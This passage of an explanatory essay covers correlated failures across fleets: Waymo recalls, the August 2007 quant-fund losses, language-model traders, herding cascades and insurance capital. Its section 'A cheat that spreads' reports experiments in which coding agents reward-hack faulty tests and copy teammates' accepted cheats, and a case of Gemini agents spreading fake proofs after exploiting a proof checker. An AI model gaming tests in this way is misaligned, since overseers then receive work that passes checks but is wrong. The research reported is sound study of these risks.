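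Waymo issued further recalls, each covering thousands of cars. The details of the first two in 2026 are in *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) and *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported the two from November, which appear to cover the whole fleet.

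| Fault | Recall | Cars | Generation of driving system | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 5th | New software |
| Driving into floodwater | May 2026 | 3,791 | 5th and 6th | Tighter limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 5th | New software |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th | No freeway driving |
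| Ignoring police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | 5th and 6th | New software |

The construction-zone mistakes came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven Waymos drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo began updating the software in June and gradually restored freeway rides from late July, but its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, without causing a collision. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

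### What the crash record can and cannot tell

Waymo's record on ordinary crashes is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

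An independent study also found fewer crashes with Waymo's cars, though the difference was smaller. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

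This kind of risk does average out. Nearly half of the injury crashes on Waymo's list were rear-end collisions, and the institute found that driverless cars were seldom the ones that hit the vehicle ahead. A driver who brakes too late in Phoenix doesn't make another driver more likely to do so in Los Angeles. Waymo's margins of error depend on this because they come from the Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent events. With about 183 injury crashes, the 95% range runs from roughly 157 to 211. For crashes like these, the aggregation argument works much as it does in Thoma's lane-changing example with independent outcomes.

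But that range accounts only for random variation in separate crashes, not for an event that would affect many cars at once. The near misses described above hardly appear in the crash record. The school-bus and closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

The risk from a rare common factor should also be measured per year rather than per mile. Ten times as many cars drive ten times as many miles in a year, but they are not exposed to ten times as many earthquakes. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If a disaster that injured people in many cars at once happened every two years on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in six years. Six years without such a disaster therefore only just rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and they cannot rule out a lower one, however many miles the cars drove.

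Such an event would not have to involve much of the fleet. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If 1.2% of a fleet of 4,488 cars had serious crashes on one day, that would cancel the whole advantage. (Even then, Waymo would only have drawn level with human drivers.)

The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could do the same, and could also block roads and leave injured people needing ambulances. The engineer Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

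### One repair for every car

Sharing software also helps the fleet. Someone who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may drive more carefully afterwards, but other drivers learn nothing from it. After a few incidents, Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days.

A fault can therefore be common to every car on one version of the software and absent from the versions before and after. In the analogy of the box of biased coins, each release is a new coin drawn for the whole fleet. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many releases as well as many streets, so they are better evidence of how safe its software usually is than of how safe the latest version is. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a similar point to Sataua. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show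 with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

A new version does not always fix an old fault. The flooding recall covered two generations of the driving system, and cars began entering closed freeway lanes again after the June update.

Repair also works better against scattered failures than against sudden ones. Waymo finished its repair eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident. In the power cut, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged. Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo has since added an alert for such surges and can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars need not ask for help at dark signals. That should shorten the queue, but it also creates a new common factor, because a mistaken message would mislead every car that received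 it.

### Staged release and mixed versions

In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few cars first and adds more only if nothing goes wrong. If it catches a fault while 5% of the fleet has the new version, it avoids about 95% of the harm the fault would have done across the whole fleet in that time.

Catching the fault that early is difficult. The whole fleet collected its 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks. At that rate, a two-week trial on 5% of the cars would have had about a 15% chance of producing a citation. A 95% chance would have required about 90% of the cars. Waymo's own monitoring improves these odds, since it found the first known incident without a citation. Even so, the August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first known incident came after that.

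When new software is a repair, releasing it cautiously leaves some cars with the fault for longer. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, nine days after the repair began to reach cars. It makes sense to release an urgent repair faster than a new feature, though a hurried repair can introduce a new fault.

A company could also keep several versions in service permanently. Suppose each version has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that stops every car running it, and the flaws are independent:

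| Versions in a fleet of 4,488 | Chance that any cars stop | Cars stopped by one flaw | Chance that all cars stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4,488 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 2,244 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1,122 | 1 in 100 million |

The expected number of stopped cars is about 45 in every row. Running more versions makes stoppages more frequent but smaller, which may do less harm in total if tow trucks and remote assistants can keep up. But if half the risk comes from code that all the versions share, the chance that every car stops cannot fall below 0.5%. Even deliberately different programs can fail together, and successive releases from one company are likely to have much more in common.

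Each extra version also needs its own testing and millions of miles of evidence. If the newest version has 20% fewer crashes than the old one, leaving half the fleet on the old one gives up half of that improvement. Mixed software would probably have helped little in San Francisco on 20 December, because cars on every version would have been waiting for the same remote assistants.

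## Trading systems that take the same side

Investment funds can harm one another through prices, much as Waymo's cars in San Francisco delayed one another through a shared queue for help. When a large fund sells shares quickly, the price drops, and every other fund that owns the same stock loses money, even if it runs different software and knows nothing about the seller.

### August 2007

In the first half of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds lost between 5% and 30%. These funds used statistical models to pick shares to buy and an equal value of shares to sell short. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls. A rise or fall in the whole market should have made little difference to them. Each fund typically held several hundred positions, so it relied on something like the aggregation argument. David Viniar,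 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct the episode. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind on about 3,700 US stocks. Each day, the strategy buys the stocks that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best, so it profits if part of the movement reverses.

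| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Simulated strategy | Simulated strategy with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With 8:1 leverage, $25 of the fund's own money supports $100 of shares bought and $100 sold short, so a 1% loss on the $100 costs the fund 4% of its money. Such a fund would have lost a quarter of its money in three days, although the market rose on the first two. Without leverage, the three-day loss was 6.85%. That was 7.6 standard deviations, based on how much the strategy's returns varied in 2006 and assuming the days were independent.

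Most of the loss was reversed on Friday. Based on the table's figures, a leveraged fund that kept all its positions from Tuesday to Friday lost about 7%, one that sold half on Thursday evening lost about 16%, and one that sold everything lost 25%. Many managers had to sell because lenders withdraw credit as losses mount.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds of this kind had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. Closing short positions also meant buying back shares that similar funds had sold short, which pushed those prices up. The other funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same direction. The rebound supports this account, because a change in the companies' prospects would have had a more lasting effect. But Khandani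 and Lo call their explanation tentative. Several funds might instead have chosen to reduce their borrowing at about the same time, without realising how many others held the same shares.

In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling began in July and intensified on the morning of 6 August. Some of the traders who normally buy when others sell seem to have withdrawn from 8 August. The records also suggest which shares the funds had in common. In early August, five well-known measures for choosing shares, such as recent performance and price relative to book value, explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between companies. Before July that year, the five-day average had stayed below 5%.

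The funds could end up with similar positions without copying one another, because they studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk. Khandani and Lo also imagine a strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. The strategy makes no economic sense, but if several large funds followed it and one had to sell quickly, they would all lose money.

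A fund with sound forecasts could still lose money because too many others had acted on the same forecasts with borrowed money. This differs from the cases of language models and school-bus software, which involved shared mistakes.

### Why past returns gave little warning

A manager who looked for a comparable crisis would have found August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered the losses that ruined it. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the share-trading strategy lost money on only three days that month and made a large profit overall. The manager therefore had reason to think that trouble in the bond markets would not spread to this kind of fund.

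However, the strategy had become much more crowded since then. As money flowed in, its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 9:1 instead of 2:1. More funds therefore held similar positions with more borrowed money, and a forced sale that the market could have absorbed in 1998 might now move prices against all of them.

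Correlations measured in calm years would hardly show this. Suppose twenty funds have daily returns that are independent on ordinary days, each with a standard deviation of 0.5%. On one day in 1,000, a forced sale costs every fund 3%. There is a 37% chance that four years of records contain no such day, in which case the measured correlation will be close to zero. Even over a very long period, it is only about 0.03. An investor who divides her money equally among the funds sees a standard deviation of about 0.11% on ordinary days. When the forced sale comes, she loses 3%, or about 27 standard deviations. The multiple is that large mainly because she calculated the standard deviation without any forced-sale days.

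There were some signs of danger. Khandani and Lo found that correlations between different types of hedge fund had risen, especially after 2004. The correlations for the 1990s were noticeably lower when they left out August 1998, so much of the measurable dependence came from a single month of crisis. An analysis by Rothman, which they quote, concluded that the risk models of 2007 "understated the risks" because they did not allow for the funds "creating our own contagion".

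### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Lo returned to the subject with a different group of researchers, this time to study language models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether more capable models trade more alike, and whether that makes a market less stable. They divided each trade into two parts:

Trade = λ × (true value − price) + residual

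The first part, the corrective one, pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and λ measures how strongly a model responds to the gap. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. If a model usually buys 1.2 shares for every dollar of underpricing, the corrective part is 24 shares. If it actually buys 30, the residual is six. The model might have bought those six in response to a recent price rise, spare cash or an analyst's opinion, so a residual is not necessarily a mistake. If different traders' residuals are correlated, they leave a risk floor, which is a level of risk that adding more traders does not remove.

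Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and removed the corrective part, then compared the residuals for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. This held when capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 48% with Chatbot Arena, but sharing a provider had no significant effect of its own. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of just under 0.5, so averaging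 even a very large group of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Ross and colleagues call the result a capability paradox, because improving each model could make the whole market riskier. The evidence for this is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. There is even less evidence for the finding about providers. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find that models from the same company made more of the same mistakes.

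A higher correlation also does not by itself raise the risk floor. Suppose two weak models respond to analysts' views in exactly the same way, and this shared response has a variance of 1. Each model also adds erratic variation of its own, with a variance of 1. Two better models share the same response but add erratic variation of only 0.25:

| | Variance of one model's residual | Correlation | Risk floor |
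|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better models | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 |

The better models are more correlated only because they are less erratic, and a large group of them is exactly as risky as a large group of the weaker ones. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if correlation increases enough to outweigh the fall in variance. But they report a single floor for all seven models, so their figures do not show whether better models have a higher one.

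The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for language models that answer test questions. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the gap. If a rising price or a favourable analyst is a good reason to buy, and better models are more likely to respond to it, their agreement counts as correlated residual even though it is well founded.

### One false story for every trader

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market that traded a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of a language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The price rose when traders wanted to buy more than they wanted to sell, and fell when they wanted to sell more. Each market contained only one kind of language model, and the researchers ran each set-up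 five times.

When the traders had roughly accurate information about the asset's value, the price stayed closer to the true value the more language models there were. In markets with no random traders, the remaining error ranged from about 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to about 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded the most cautiously. Correlated trades are useful in this situation because traders who all recognize that an asset is too cheap will correct its price faster by buying together.

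In another version, every trader read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. Suppose the displayed value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still 100. A trader who trusts the displayed value buys, but one who believes the comments puts the true value at only 92 to 96 and sells.

The average error now grew with the share of language models. In markets made up entirely of them, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. When Ross and colleagues supplied vague, mixed commentary instead, every order from a language model moved the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, compared with 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three and did worst, which fits the idea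 of a capability paradox, but three models with three runs each are too few to establish a trend.

This test is extreme because the comments both misled the models and told them how to trade, and nobody in the market contradicted them. A trader who obeys will push the price away from the true value, so the experiment measures obedience as well as correlation. To separate the two, researchers could give half the traders comments that the value was too high and the other half comments that it was too low. If the price then stayed near the true value, the damage in the original test must have come from the shared direction of the errors. Ross and colleagues varied the proportion of language models but not the total number of traders, so they did not directly test whether the risk stays the same as a market grows.

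The only other traders in the simulation acted at random, but real markets also have investors who profit by correcting pricing errors. Khandani and Lo think that new money from buyers who noticed the distorted prices may have helped cause the rebound on 10 August 2007.

### Investors who disagreed, and algorithms that learned to run

Identical copies of a model do not always take the same side. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, each with one share, and 30 of them can choose to redeem it now for a certain payment of 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss:

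Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Both choices pay the same at 20 redemptions.

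Anand and colleagues first used 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, with identical prompts and a setting that minimises randomness. The copies all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high, but they split in the middle range. Some expected the others to stay because that was best for everyone. Others expected a rush to redeem, assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or avoided the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to lead the copies to different conclusions.

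Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every result. With no risk of default, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56. The researchers then changed the payoff so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the expected value unchanged. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often, even in conditions where staying was always better.

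The algorithms redeemed even when staying was better because they learned from individual results rather than expected values. Take θ = 0.8, where staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default lowers an investor's score for staying by 10%, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to below 1, and redeeming then looks better. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough that such a streak is likely to occur. After that, the investor rarely tries staying again, so its low score is never corrected. Its redemptions also cost the remaining investors money, which lowers their scores for staying too. An algorithm with a risk-neutral objective ends up acting like a very risk-averse investor, and so do all its copies. When a default still paid 0.75 instead of nothing, the algorithms no longer redeemed in conditions where staying was always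 better.

### Why one group agreed and the other did not

Anand and colleagues' thirty language models all made the same choice except where the right choice depended on a guess about the other investors, and there the prompt contained no hint about what to guess. Ross and colleagues' traders usually had something definite to act on, either a gap between price and value or comments indicating which figure to use. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model when they compared seven models, which removes much of the kind of disagreement between copies that Anand and colleagues observed.

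Another of Anand and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They gave each language-model investor its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure. Although the investors now had different information, their reasoning became more alike. They all decided to redeem if their estimate fell below a certain cut-off, and expected the others to do the same. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on different sides of the cut-off.

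Anand and colleagues regard the original disagreement as a problem because it makes the outcome harder to predict, but it can also limit the damage. At θ = 0.6, if 15 of the 30 active investors redeem, those who stay get 1.07 each instead of 1.20. If all 30 redeem, the remaining 20 get 0.75 each.

Relying on such disagreement in a real crisis would be unwise. The experiment covers a single decision by copies of one model from 2025, with only three rounds of each test. Investors in a crisis also read the news, and a widely shared report that others are withdrawing their money could give them the common expectation that the prompt left out.

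### Warnings from central banks

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that future use of advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions. The firms might then act alike in a crisis and make it worse.

The experimental evidence so far, including Ross and colleagues' and Anand and colleagues' studies, comes from simulations. Ross and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, as a real case of similar algorithms acting together. Like the events of August 2007, that crash involved older kinds of trading software.

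At the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier described how newer trading systems might go wrong. His example, in Brunnermeier (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, is a system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates. It may learn simply to hold long-term bonds, which did well throughout that period, and keep holding them after rates start to rise. Brunnermeier describes only one system, but firms that train on the same data could all end up with the same losing position.

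Researchers disagree about the remedy. Anand and colleagues favour trading halts and want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use. Brunnermeier considers such halts "partly an illusion" if people cannot understand how AI agents reason, and would rather keep some markets separate so that people can still run them if the AI systems fail. Ross and colleagues propose audits that measure how strongly the behaviour of different models is correlated.

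Such audits might have found the common patterns behind the funds' trades in 2007, but regulators would also have needed to know how much each fund held and had borrowed. Khandani and Lo noted at the time that no regulator could obtain the data needed to measure that risk directly. Audits of models alone would still miss it, because funds with very different software can own the same shares, and a forced sale by one hurts the others.

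## Agents that copy one another

Copying can link the outcomes of agents that share no model, data or flaw, whereas the funds of August 2007 held similar positions without copying one another. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each of 100 people also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favour B. But the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A.

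The second person can tell that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and picks A as well. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and picks A for the same reason. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Nobody in the queue reasons badly, but each person who ignores a tip also withholds it from everyone behind.

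### How often the whole line is wrong

An informational cascade occurs when people who have seen earlier choices do best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades lead to the wrong choice. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal about its quality and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

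The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person adopts even if her own signal is bad. Her signal cancels out the first person's, but the second person's choice still counts slightly in favour, because he was more likely to adopt if the thing is good. Adopting therefore has a 5/9 chance of being right. Everyone after her faces the same evidence and adopts too.

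If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. Writing p for the chance that a signal is right, the result for a long line is:

Chance that the line settles on the wrong choice = (1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

At p = 2/3, the chance that a long line is wrong is 2/7, or about 29%. The line is right 71% of the time, which is hardly better than one person with one signal (67%) and worse than a majority vote of three people who choose separately (74%). If people with balanced evidence follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the line is wrong 20% of the time.

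| 100 people whose signals are right two times in three | Expected number who choose correctly | Standard deviation | Chance that most choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses alone | 67 | 4.7 | under 0.1% |
| Everyone sees all earlier choices | 71 | 45 | 29% |
| The first 20 choose alone, the rest see all earlier choices | 89 | 19 | 5% |

Copying slightly raises the expected number of correct choices, so a risk-neutral designer choosing between the first two rows would allow it. But it removes nearly all the diversification, because after the first few choices everyone is right or wrong together. The arrangement in the last row does better on average than either of the first two. Banerjee proved in a related model that people who don't yet know their place in a large enough queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

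A thousand matching choices in a cascade contain no more evidence than the first two, so, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, a little new public information can overturn the cascade. In this example, a single public signal that contradicts the crowd is enough to make the next person use her own signal again, even though the public signal is no more reliable than the private ones.

People behave this way in the laboratory, at least in simple cases. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants to guess in turn which of two urns a ball had come from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

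### Language models as traders

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each round, an asset was worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders acted in turn, and each saw a list of the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Each trader had to say what it would do if the signal pointed to 100 and if it pointed to 0, so a trader that gave the same answer for both was ignoring the signal.

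Unlike the restaurants, the asset had a price. In one version, the price adjusted fully to the information in each trade, so following the crowd was never profitable. In another, it adjusted too little, and following the crowd was sometimes profitable. In a third, it stayed at 50, as in a classic cascade, and following the crowd was profitable once buyers outnumbered sellers by two or sellers outnumbered buyers by two.

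| Price | Traders | Bought on a good signal, sold on a bad one | Made the same trade on either signal | Made the same trade, with the majority | Following the majority would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | Professionals | 46% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Adjusts fully | Models | 61% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Adjusts too little | Professionals | 51% | 12% | 6% | 40% |
| Adjusts too little | Models | 97% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
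| Fixed | Models | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

The models never followed the majority, and when they ignored their signals they traded against it. But the professionals followed the majority in only about one decision in twenty, according to a breakdown that Hansen and Lee (2026) added in a later version of the paper, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the overall figures for ignored signals suggest.

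The models also stayed independent partly by mistake. About two-thirds of their explanations relied on the signal alone and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that with a bad signal the asset was worth 30 on average, and decided to sell. Given what the earlier trades revealed, the asset was worth 83.

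Hansen and Lee told the models when following others would be profitable. In the version of the experiment where the price adjusts too little, the models then followed in 47% of decisions, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A bank would want that improvement, so trading systems in use may well copy more than these models did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that whether herding is rational makes no difference to the risk floor, because both kinds make extreme losses worse.

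In a discussion of the paper, the economist Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI, since nearly everything it can read is public (Liu, in *AI and Financial Stability*). Models that read the same news can make the same trade without seeing one another's trades, and the paper's experiment doesn't measure that. It did find one example of a shared flaw, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time when red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one.

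### A cheat that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found far more copying. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and preregistered each one by recording its design and predictions beforehand.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer, for example, counted as cheating.

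Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each submission accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These two figures alone don't prove that agents copied. Some problems may tempt every agent to cheat, in which case a cheat in the record and a cheat by the next agent would have the same cause. Vaid's other experiments control for this by planting the record. Agents got the same problems and instructions, and only one feature of the record differed between groups, so the record must have caused any differences in cheating. With no cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time, compared with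 96% when the record contained one accepted cheat. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. In another experiment, every group saw the same cheat. When the record described it as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, but when one more line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did.

Catching cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 34% of the agents that then saw those submissions in the record still cheated.

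Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid controlled only where the first cheat was, and cheating was rising from round to round anyway. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. But in teams of 256 with nothing in the record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so group size does not explain the spread.

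The first 14 experiments, including the networks and the 94% figure, used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

Cheating can spread among agents without anyone planting the first example. The technology site tbreak described a 2026 case study in which Google DeepMind researchers set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake proofs of all the remaining problems had spread through a shared library. Other agents checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints.

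### Why the models copied in one study and not in the other

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 copied readily in Vaid's study, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released within a few months of it, never followed the crowd in Hansen and Lee's study.

A more likely reason is the difference in what the agents could gain from others. Hansen and Lee's traders could calculate an answer from their own signal in one line of arithmetic, while using the earlier trades required a further inference that they mostly failed to make. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass. A teammate's code gave them a method that worked, and the label suggested that they were allowed to use it. The method and the permission each seem to matter separately. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents with nothing to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases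 when they knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

Models also copied one another a lot on matters of taste, where no calculation gives the answer. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. When agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, all 13 models shifted from the choices they made alone. Most shifted more than people had in a similar experiment from 2006, though those people listened to the songs. Models built to reason before answering were less susceptible. To test directly whether vague evidence leads models to copy, researchers could give the same models clear evidence in some rounds and vague evidence in others, and see when they start to follow.

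### What a test of one agent misses

When Hashemi and colleagues had agents choose alone, any two groups of 720 ranked the songs almost identically, as the law of large numbers would suggest. When agents could see the counts, eight groups with the same model and songs ended up with very different favourites. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown only the first result.

A rough calculation with Vaid's figures shows how much the risk depends on who sees whom. Suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time alone, 94% of the time after seeing a cheat and 4% of the time after seeing honest work. In each team, one agent goes first and the others see only that agent's work:

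| 1,000 agents | Expected cheats | Standard deviation | Chance that at least half cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work alone | 70 | 8 | practically 0% |
| 100 separate teams of ten | 100 | 24 | practically 0% |
| One team of 1,000 | 103 | 230 | 7% |

A test of a single agent gives 7% in every row. The second row is still fairly safe because the teams can't see one another, so their results average out. In the third row, the outcome depends on one agent, much as in the earlier example of systems that copy a single leader. If any agent's cheating can start the copying, the risk is even higher in large groups. The chance that at least one agent cheats unprompted is 52% in a group of ten and 99.9% in a group of 100.

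A group of agents that copy one another can still be predictable. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. An agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, though the fraction was the same. Forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were wrong about how far posts spread. Once Baumann and Starnini had measured how a single agent responds to each number of contacts, they could predict how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed. This worked because the agents had no memory and knew only what the prompt told them. Agents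 with long histories would be much harder to test this way.

A designer can also change what agents see. In Vaid's experiments, after a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

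## Why insurers are wary of AI risks

A company whose AI agents might all fail together can try to pass the cost on to an insurer. The insurer relies on its own version of the aggregation argument, taking on thousands of risks and charging each customer little more than the average loss.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million, or $10,000 per policy, whether or not the claims are correlated. But it also has to hold capital for the years when claims exceed that amount. EU rules require enough to survive 199 years out of 200.

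| How the 10,000 policies are linked | Standard deviation of yearly claims | Capital needed beyond expected claims | Capital per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $27 million | $2,700 |
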